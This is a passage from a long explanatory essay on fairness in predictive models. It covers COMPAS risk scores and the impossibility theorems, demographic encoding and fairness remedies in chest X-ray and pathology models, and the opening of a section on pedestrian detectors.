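COMPAS does not use race as an input. Its developer, equivant, does not publish the formula, but told ProPublica that it includes education and whether the defendant has a job. ProPublica also reported that the scores come from 137 questions. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of those questions measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

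The score is only moderately accurate. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) puts its accuracy at around 65%, about the same as for predictions by people with no expertise in criminal justice.

### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica got the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. It kept those scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested again within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and some minor violations. The table uses ProPublica's counts, and "flagged" means a medium or high score.

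| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Differences in criminal record explain only part of this gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calculated that the odds of a false flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

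ProPublica found wrong matches in 3.75% of a sample of 400 records, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a processing mistake in the two-year data that many later studies reused. If such a mistake left too many people with new arrests in the data, it would inflate the base rates and the precision. It would affect the two error rates much less, because each error rate is calculated among people with the same outcome.

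In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that the score was racially biased. It argued that a flag meant about the same risk in both groups, as the precision figures show. The same is roughly true of individual scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 were arrested again. ProPublica replied that it agreed that 60% of flags were correct, but objected to how the errors were distributed between the two groups.

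Each side was right about the measure it chose. Precision matters to a judge, who knows the score but not what the defendant will do. The false positive rate matters to defendants who would not reoffend, because it is their chance of being labeled high risk anyway.

Northpointe's defence is weaker for sex than for race. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, so the rating overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

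### Why the measures conflict

The conflict follows from counting. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p. The score correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If its precision is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

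$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, the score has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, but their base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
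| Wrong flags (two for every three correct) | 200 | 120 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Group A has more correct flags, so with the same precision it also has more wrong ones, and these are spread over a smaller pool of people who are not arrested again. Lowering A's false positive rate to 17% at that precision would allow only 86 wrong flags and 129 correct ones. The score would then miss 74% of the people in A who are later arrested again. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off for COMPAS. If its precision for Black defendants equalled its precision for white defendants, matching the white false positive rate would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%.

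Chouldechova's result is that when base rates differ, a score with equal precision in both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. (Strictly, a rule that never flags anyone wrongly also escapes, even if it misses many people, but no realistic risk score is that precise.)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions, which were calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

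The reason takes a few lines. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average for people without it, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then each group must satisfy

$$p = py + (1-p)x, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-y}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the left-hand side must be too. But with base rates of 50% and 30%, the left-hand side is 1 for one group and 0.43 for the other. This contradiction is avoided only if x = 0 and y = 1, when the division is undefined and every prediction is certain and correct.

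The theorem also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk, so getting rid of the software would not remove the conflict, and it could lose some benefits. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an experiment in Virginia in which agencies that used guidelines based on a risk score were nearly twice as likely to release defendants, and the defendants they released were on average less risky than those released by other agencies.

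The harm from this conflict depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag added 60 days in jail, the 21-point gap in false positive rates would mean that, among people with no new arrest, Black defendants would spend an average of 13 more days in jail than white defendants. If a flag added only 10 days, the same score would produce a difference of about two days. If a flag led to help instead of jail, a false positive could even benefit the defendant.

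### Accepting small differences

Courts may not need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues allowed the two error rates and the precision to each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points. Many combinations of these three measures then became possible when base rates were less than 20 points apart. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on such work to argue that the practical trade-offs are often smaller than impossibility results suggest.

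Bell and colleagues also searched five real data sets, none of them about crime, for selections of people that met all three conditions. They usually found some, but not always. For a Ukrainian-language exam, they found none when comparing male and female students, although the base rates were only 6.4 points apart (4.3% for female students and 10.7% for male students). Because the search used the true outcomes to choose people, it showed only that a fair selection existed. Building a model that could find one in advance is harder.

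In the invented example, a 5-point tolerance is not enough. Even if we use it as favourably as possible, with a precision of 62.5% in A and 57.5% in B and false negative rates of 42.5% and 37.5%, the false positive rates are still about 35% and 20%. The same tolerance would be enough for a much better score, with precision around 85% and false negative rates around 20%, because the false positive rates would then be less than 4 points apart.

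In the COMPAS data, the base rates are 12 points apart, which is just close enough in theory for all three measures to be within 5 points of each other across the two groups. If the figures for white defendants stayed the same, Black defendants could have a false positive rate of 28%, a false negative rate of 53% and a precision of 64%. This would spare about 290 of the 805 Black defendants who were wrongly flagged, but miss about 470 more of the 1,901 who were arrested again. Whether this is an improvement depends on how we weigh needless detention against crime, which the theorems don't address.

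Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, measured a different conflict, between equal selection rates and equal error rates. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates and ρ the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. They proved that in each group

$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \leq \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_a - p_b|},$$

where TPR is the true positive rate. The left-hand side measures how well the decision separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. It is 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants in ProPublica's counts, so with base rates 12 points apart, the two gaps must add up to at least 3.5 percentage points. In fact they add up to about 45. The difference in base rates therefore forces only a small conflict between these two measures. A rule with equal error rates could come close to equal selection rates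 as well, but it would have to give up calibration.

The theorem in the paper's title gives a more pessimistic result, that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness tests and still fail another. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that developers should choose fairness measures for the people a decision affects, and suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice.

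Changing the data or the outcome is a less reliable way to avoid the conflict. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study that resampled hiring data to equalise base rates. The groups appeared to be at parity on the usual measures, but audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%. For outcomes with more than two values, such as the number of new arrests, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the conflict can disappear because differences at some values cancel differences at others. The conflict returns if one group's share of the people at each value rises or falls steadily as the outcome increases and certain other conditions also hold.

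### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Corbett-Davies and colleagues object to comparing error rates at all. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk is above 40%, and its risk estimates are perfectly accurate. In group A, 500 people have a risk of 60% and 500 have a risk of 10%. In group B, all 1,000 have a risk of 35%. The base rate is 35% in both groups. The court detains 500 people from A, including 200 of the 650 who would not have reoffended, and no one from B. The false positive rate is therefore 31% in A and zero in B.

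The court applied the same threshold to everyone, so it is hard to see how it treated A unfairly. The error rates differ because A's risks are more spread out. Economists call this problem infra-marginality, meaning that averages over everyone above a threshold are a poor guide to where the threshold is. The problem arises here even though the base rates are equal, so it is broader than the one in the impossibility theorems.

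Comparing men and women provides another argument against requiring equal false positive rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that base rates of offending differ far more between men and women than between racial groups. A calibrated score therefore tends to give men a higher false positive rate, and few people would consider that discrimination against men.

But calibration and a single threshold can also hide discrimination. Suppose group B really had the same mix of risks as A, but the developer ignored the information that distinguished its members. Everyone in B would score 35%, which would still be correct on average, and the court would release them all, including 500 people with a risk of 60%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a similar example themselves. The scores and outcomes look the same whether everyone in B really has the same risk or the developer ignored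 information, so an auditor needs to see the inputs.

Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that a court used a harsher standard for one group. They still show which group the court's mistakes harm more, which is a reason to look for better predictors or less harmful consequences. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes a middle position, in which how large an error-rate gap we should tolerate depends on the difference in base rates.

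### A separate threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, proposes equalising error rates without retraining the model, by setting a different threshold on an existing score for each group. One threshold per group is enough to equalise the true positive rates alone. Equalising both error rates may also require randomising some decisions, because there may be no fixed thresholds that give every group the same two rates.

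If we apply their method to ProPublica's table, using only the flags and not the scores behind them, the most accurate way to equalise both error rates is to remove about 15% of Black defendants' flags at random and flag about 19% of the white defendants who had low scores, also at random. Both error rates would then be about 38% in both groups. Overall accuracy would fall from 65% to 62%, and precision for white defendants from 59% to 51%.

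Courts should not decide at random whom to jail. With the full scores, a court could instead mostly equalize error rates by raising the threshold for Black defendants and lowering it for white defendants, which would lose less accuracy. But equal error rates would still limit both groups to the accuracy the score can achieve in the group it predicts less well. In tests on COMPAS and two sets of income data, Matsui Smola and Smola found that exact equality did not reduce accuracy for the harder-to-predict group, and that the whole loss fell on the other group. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts badly.

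Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how fairness requirements would affect public safety. They trained their own model, without race, on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, and defined the outcome as an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then compared detention rules that each detained 30% of defendants. Using a single risk threshold for everyone prevented more violent crime than any other rule, but it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent arrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table compares this rule with the best rule under each fairness requirement.

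| Requirement | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single threshold would have released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

For every 100 violent crimes that released defendants would commit under the single threshold, they would commit about 107 under equal false positive rates. That increase is a real harm, but a policymaker could reasonably accept it to avoid detaining harmless Black defendants at more than twice the rate of harmless white defendants. The estimate holds the detention rate at 30% and ignores long-term effects. A court could instead offer more people supervision or support, which might reduce both crime and needless detention.

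Separate thresholds also mean treating two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. Federal law forbids this for employment tests, and a defendant detained under the lower threshold would have an obvious complaint. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that, for a model trained on the COMPAS data, making a low-risk rating equally reliable in both groups also required very different thresholds. Someone might want equal reliability because, in ProPublica's counts, 35% of Black defendants with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants with low scores.

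### Arrests instead of crimes

All these figures count arrests, but the score is meant to predict crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Many people who reoffend therefore never appear as reoffenders in the data. If police catch a larger share of one group's reoffenders, that group's base rate will look too high relative to the other's.

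Suppose police arrest 80% of the people in group A who reoffend and 50% of those in group B. If a risk score is perfectly calibrated for arrests, a score of 40% corresponds to a 50% chance of reoffending in group A (0.40 / 0.80) and an 80% chance in group B (0.40 / 0.50). A court that applied the same threshold to both groups would hold group A to a harsher standard. Northpointe's test would not detect this fault, which the hospital score also had.

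Whether arrest data are racially biased depends on the crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders. For violent crime, the racial makeup of offenders described by victims roughly matches that of people arrested. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' estimates of public safety costs use violent arrests, so this objection affects them less than it affects ProPublica's general reoffending figures. Still, a rough match in the totals doesn't show that two people who commit the same crime are equally likely to be arrested.

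Biased arrest records can also distort tests of the score. Auditors often compare Black and white defendants with similar arrest histories, but if police arrest Black people more readily, the Black defendants may have committed fewer crimes than the white defendants. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) therefore estimates total offending in Harris County, Texas, by dividing arrests by the arrest rate that national surveys suggest for each crime and group. For example, 100 arrests at an arrest rate of 20% would imply 500 offences. The paper argues that comparing people by arrests alone can make risk scores seem less biased than they are. The correction depends on the surveys being accurate, but an auditor can vary the assumed arrest rates and see whether the conclusion changes. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) takes a similar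 approach, with a parameter for the amount of bias in the labels.

Better inputs may help too, as they did with the hospital score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues combined real arrest records with simulated reoffending and found that the best choice of inputs depended on the assumed relationship between arrests and reoffending.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite the bias in arrest records to challenge the idea that fairness makes predictions less accurate. They report that common prediction models increase the racial bias already present in the COMPAS data, and that fairness constraints need not worsen predictions of who actually reoffends. A constraint that moves predictions away from biased arrest records may make them look less accurate while bringing them closer to actual reoffending.

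They are right that measuring accuracy against arrests can overstate how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. But they also acknowledge that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. Without reliable figures on who commits crimes, nobody can be confident that a constraint has corrected the bias by the right amount, or that it doesn't reduce true accuracy. If reoffending rates were in fact equal, the impossibility theorems would no longer rule out a score that met all the conditions, but a developer would still need a label that recorded reoffending accurately to build one.

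## Chest X-ray models that can tell a patient's race

A reviewer who suspects that a hiring model or a risk score uses proxies can start by reading its list of inputs. This doesn't help with a model that reads chest X-rays, because its inputs are tens of thousands of brightness values that mean little individually. Radiologists generally believed that identifying a patient's race from these images was almost impossible.

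### What the models can recognise

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks, which learn directly from the pixels, can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Most of the work used three large collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. The table gives the AUC for each test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

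| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection it learned from | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from another collection | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Age and breast density, no image | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses, no image | 0.52–0.61 |
| Body mass index, no image | 0.52–0.55 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build, no image | 0.64–0.65 |

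The rows without an image show tests of whether the networks could be relying on average differences between racial groups in body build and disease rates. None of these facts, alone or together, predicted race nearly as well as the images did. The networks also recognised race in X-rays of patients with no recorded disease. Black patients have denser bones on average, but clipping the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, made little difference to the networks' accuracy.

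The researchers then damaged the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. The networks still predicted race well. In most cases, they did as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They did better than chance even with images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. This is an extreme case of redundant encoding, because blanking out one part of the image leaves the same information elsewhere.

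Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that explained the result. Disease may play a larger part than most of their results suggest. When they trained a network on data in which every group had the same mix of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. The main text does not discuss this drop, which could also come from training on fewer images. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of just 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays, perhaps because of how it reused a network trained on other hospitals' data.

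Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, and their results don't show that it is a biological one. They note that people vary more genetically within races than between them. They included only Asian, Black and White patients, because other groups were too small or the hospitals had recorded them inconsistently.

### Ill patients whom models call healthy

Before that study, researchers had found that models trained to detect disease made different errors for different groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) defines underdiagnosis as falsely calling a patient healthy, an error that can leave someone untreated when they most need care. As Gichoya and colleagues summarise the result, a hospital using such models would wrongly call more Black and female patients healthy than White and male patients. Having fewer of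 these patients in the training data did not fully explain the racial gaps.

Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed studies of the Boston and Stanford collections and found true positive rates that differed by 6 to 28 percentage points between groups defined by sex, age or race.

Researchers disagree about how much of the racial gap is due to race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that the gap tends to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the mix of diseases. For example, suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients under 40 and 10% of older ones, whatever their race. If half of the ill Black patients and a fifth of the ill White patients are under 40, the model will miss 20% of the Black patients and 14% of the White patients. Comparing patients of the same age would remove the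 gap.

The extra Black patients whom this model misses are just as ill whatever the reason they are missed, so the adjusted figure does not make the disparity acceptable. The figure is still useful to the developer because it shows that they should improve the model's performance for younger patients.

### Whether a disease model uses what it encodes

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their experiments do not show that disease models recognise race and treat patients differently because of it. A network trained to find pneumonia might not use information about race. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless connect the two findings when they write that models "appear to make use of this capability".

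Researchers first check whether a disease model encodes race, meaning that its internal numbers carry information about it. A network turns an image into a few hundred or thousand numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into a prediction. The researchers leave the rest of the network unchanged and train a new final layer to predict race, which it can do only if the features contain information about race.

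But disease models may encode race by accident. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* cites work showing that they encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs rather than medical images. This suggests that the disease models relied on race very little, if at all.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a more direct test for shortcuts, which they defined as effects of a patient's group that make a model less fair without making it much more accurate. The test gives a disease model a second task, such as predicting the patient's age. During training, the researchers can reward or penalise the model for encoding age. They trained 125 versions with different rewards and penalties, and checked whether the versions that encoded more about age also had larger gaps in error rates.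 If changing the encoding consistently changes the gap, the model is probably using the information.

In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with larger gaps.

| Condition and patient trait | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age: original data | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age: data altered so that patients with fluid were 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
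| Fluid around the lungs, age: data altered to remove the age difference | −0.12, not significant |
| Enlarged heart, race | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | 0.18, not significant |

The altered data show that the test can detect a shortcut the researchers deliberately added. They also show why encoding is a poor measure of unfairness. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age with balanced data and 47% with skewed data.

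The result for enlarged hearts is the best evidence here that a chest X-ray model used race. Some versions were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the developer could use one of them instead.

Acne is the counterexample. The skin model encoded age strongly and detected acne much less often in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age did not consistently change the gap. The gap may exist because acne looks different in older people, or because the model saw too few examples of it. The correlation of 0.18 was not significant, but it is close to the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs, so the evidence against a shortcut is weaker than the lack of significance suggests. The test also detects only whether a shortcut is present and doesn't measure how much harm it does.

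Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for the same relationship on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection, one for each combination of four diagnostic labels, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starting points. The labels were fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung and "No Finding", meaning the X-ray shows no disease.

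The researchers compared the rate of the more dangerous error across groups. This is the false negative rate for the three diseases and the false positive rate for "No Finding", where a positive prediction means the patient is healthy. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 reached 30 percentage points.

Models that encoded more about a group usually had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "No Finding" and age, 0.71 for fluid around the lungs and race, and 0.59 for a collapsed lung and sex. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models used demographic shortcuts. The correlations support this but do not prove it, because other differences in how the models were trained could have affected both the encoding and the gap. Brown and colleagues' test is stronger evidence because they deliberately changed the encoding.

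### Three ways to train a fairer model

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with several remedies. The simplest is to rebalance the data by training the model more often on cases from groups that have few, so that errors on those groups count for more.

Another remedy is to train the model to do better on whichever group it serves worst. Suppose 80% of the patients with enlarged hearts are older, and a developer is choosing between two versions of a model. The first misses 10% of cases in older patients and 30% in younger ones, or 14% overall. The second misses 18% and 22%, or about 19% overall. Ordinary training would favour the first version because it makes fewer mistakes overall. Worst-group training would favour the second because its higher miss rate is 22% instead of 30%. Here the younger patients gain at the expense of the older ones, so a developer needs to look at both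 groups' miss rates, not only the gap between them.

Adversarial training tries to remove the information about the group. It sets two networks against each other. One tries to predict the patient's group from the disease model's features, and the disease model earns a better training score when that prediction fails. If f produces the features, h predicts the disease and g predicts the group, training looks for

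$$\min_{f,h}\left[L_{\text{disease}}(f,h)-\lambda\min_g L_{\text{group}}(f,g)\right],$$

where each L measures prediction errors. The number λ sets how much accuracy on the disease the developer will risk in order to hide the group. At zero, this is ordinary training. Brown and colleagues' test uses the same mechanism, but also runs it in the opposite direction to make the encoding stronger.

These remedies worked well on patients from the same hospital. With ordinary training, false negative rates for enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Worst-group and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar overall AUC. Rebalancing reduced the gaps in some cases.

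Smaller gaps in error rates came with worse results on other measures. For "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. A given score therefore meant different chances of being healthy for younger and older patients, the same conflict as with COMPAS. A doctor who reads the score as a probability could be misled even though the error rates look fair.

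These methods require each patient's demographic group during training. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried one that does not. They rotated, stretched, shrank and warped the training images at random, which made demographic traits harder to learn but left signs of disease recognisable. Relative to their original size, the gaps in error rates shrank by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes, so most of each gap remained. A hospital without demographic records could still use the method, but it could not check whether the method had reduced the gaps.

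### Why a fair model can become unfair at another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on X-rays from other collections, including ones from Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnostic label and patient grouping, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation between gaps in Boston and elsewhere was positive but weak.

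The correlation between a model's fairness gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere varied greatly. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, it was 0.98, so a developer could safely have chosen the model that was fairest in Boston. For detecting a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so the same choice would probably have led to a less fair model elsewhere.

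A gap changes when a move to another hospital affects one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + (change for group 1 − change for group 2).

One model trained on the Stanford collection wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. This left women's rate 3.2 points higher than men's, a gap the developer could not have foreseen from the Stanford results.

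Hospitals differ in their patients, disease rates and images, so a correction tuned to one hospital's data can easily be wrong for another's. For example, a model that learns to offset a strong link between age and heart disease may overcorrect at a hospital where the link is weak.

A hospital buying a model usually has to rely on the developer's test results, so Yang and colleagues asked which of those results best predicts fairness elsewhere. They compared ways of choosing among models with good overall accuracy, across 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnostic label and patient grouping. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least about patients' groups led to smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal did best. A likely reason is that a model with little information about age cannot depend on a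 link between age and disease that changes from one hospital to the next.

This advice is useful for choosing a model, but it holds only on average. The evidence on race is also limited, because Stanford's was the only outside collection that recorded it. Removing demographic information from a model would sometimes be a mistake. Yang and colleagues give the example of sex and breast cancer, where a model should use the link between them as far as it reflects a real cause. The diabetes score described earlier raises the same difficulty, because it underestimated Asian patients' risk when it left out race.

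### Pathology slides and FAIR-Path

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and they do not expect a slide to reveal who the patient is. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained models to predict sex, age group and race using 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients of a New York health system. The average AUC across the organs tested was 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race. The AUC for race was highest in skin, at 0.79, and lowest in the pancreas, at 0.53, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

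Differences in disease could explain some of this, but the average AUC for predicting race fell by just 0.012 when the researchers compared only patients with similar diagnoses. Skin pigment is an obvious possible explanation for the skin result, though doctors may also take biopsies for different reasons in different groups.

Slides can also reveal which hospital prepared them, because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. In a collection drawn from many hospitals, a model could therefore guess a patient's race partly by recognising the hospital. This explanation is less likely for the New York system, which prepared its slides centrally.

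Chen and colleagues did not test whether cancer models use any of this information. In a 2025 study in *Cell Reports Medicine*, a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School had checked whether such models are less accurate for some groups of patients. According to Caruso's article for the medical school, *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*, the team tested four pathology models on slides covering 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

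The team offered several explanations for the gaps. The models had fewer slides to train on from some groups, but gaps also appeared where the numbers were similar. Some cancers are rarer in certain groups, so a model has fewer examples of them to train on. The models may also have relied on signs of mutations that are less common in some populations. Yu attributes the errors to models relying on demographic patterns, but a shortage of slides or cases could produce a gap even if a model did not use a patient's group.

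The team's remedy, FAIR-Path, uses contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples. The model learns to give different features to slides of different cancers and less weight to differences between demographic groups. Slides from two patients with the same lung cancer should get similar features even if one patient is Black and the other White. FAIR-Path concentrates on making the distinctions between cancers clearer, whereas adversarial training penalises any trace of the demographic group that a second network can find.

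FAIR-Path reduced the gaps by about 88%, much more than image distortion did for chest X-rays, but the tasks and measures differ, so the figures don't show which method is better. Yu says that the adjusted models also generalise better. Given what happened to the X-ray models outside Boston, the most informative test would be at hospitals whose slides weren't used in training. The team is now working with institutions in other countries to study bias under different clinical conditions.

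### Newer models and the decision threshold

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, but this has not removed the gaps between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one such model, trained on images and text, on 48 findings in Spanish chest X-rays. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of them, and by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults for 45. Some findings had fewer than 200 cases, so the most extreme figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

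Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, investigated where such gaps arise. They built 117 chest X-ray models from nine publicly available image networks and tested them separately on the Boston and Stanford patients. A model can be less accurate at ranking one group's ill patients above its healthy ones, which lowers the AUC for that group. It can also rank both groups equally well but give one group lower scores overall, so that a shared threshold suits one group better than the other.

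Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, patients without a disease average 0 and patients with it average 2. At a threshold of 1, the model misses 16% of the patients with the disease and raises a false alarm for 16% of those without it. In group B, every score is 0.5 lower. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups, but at the same threshold the model misses 31% of B's patients with the disease and raises a false alarm for only 7% of those without it. Lowering B's threshold to 0.5 would give the two groups the same error rates without retraining the model.

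The real models mostly followed this pattern. None showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the 117 models at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, they differed in 54 models, with a median difference of 6. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed findings.

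The pattern also appeared in 299 other models, including some built on an untrained network with random weights. Racial patterns learned during a network's initial training therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The lack of significant differences in AUC is weaker evidence than so many models would normally provide, because all of them used the same patients. Only about 500 of the Stanford test patients were Black, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

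Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. They did not test a remedy, and separate thresholds by race would raise the same objection as in court. A group's higher scores may also be correct if the disease is more common in that group. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a less contentious option from Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. This rule does not depend on race, because any patient can have either kind of X-ray.

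Erasing group information may work partly by correcting the same kind of shift. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took features from three foundation models and removed the information about sex, race and age that a simple linear model could recover. This reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis. The removal also gives each group the same average features, so a linear disease model built on them will give each group the same average score. The researchers worked out the edit using data from all their patients, including those in the test, so a hospital could not yet apply this method to new patients.

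The same edit did not improve privacy, because an attacker could tell about as well as before whether a particular patient's X-rays had been in the training data. This risk depended more on the size of the final disease model and how long it was trained. Patients whose group the features revealed most clearly were no more at risk than others.

To find out whether a threshold suits its own patients, a hospital has to compare the model's results with later diagnoses, separately for each group. Only seven of the 87 publications in Alluhaibi's review described monitoring fairness after deployment. According to Yang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test clinical AI models at outside hospitals before approval, so a model may first be tested on a new group of patients during their care.

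## Pedestrian detectors that miss some people more often

A pedestrian detector can miss people in one demographic group more often even if it has no information about groups. The X-ray models, by contrast, encoded patients' groups, and the dispute was over whether they used that information. A small person covers few pixels, a dark coat barely stands out from the road at night, and an unusual posture may be rare in the training images. If one of these is more common in some group, the detector will miss that group more often. This is the route described earlier in which the inputs work less well for some people, and it involves no proxy or biased label.

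### How researchers count a miss

A detector takes a camera image and returns rectangles, called boxes, around the people it finds, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. To test it, researchers compare these boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. The usual measure of agreement is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area shared by the two boxes}}{\text{total area the two boxes cover}}.$$

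A pedestrian normally counts as found if the overlap is above 0.5. Suppose an adult's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the right size but 10 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6, so the adult counts as found. A child at the same distance might have a box of 24 by 60 pixels. The same 10-pixel error gives an overlap of 0.41, and the child counts as missed.

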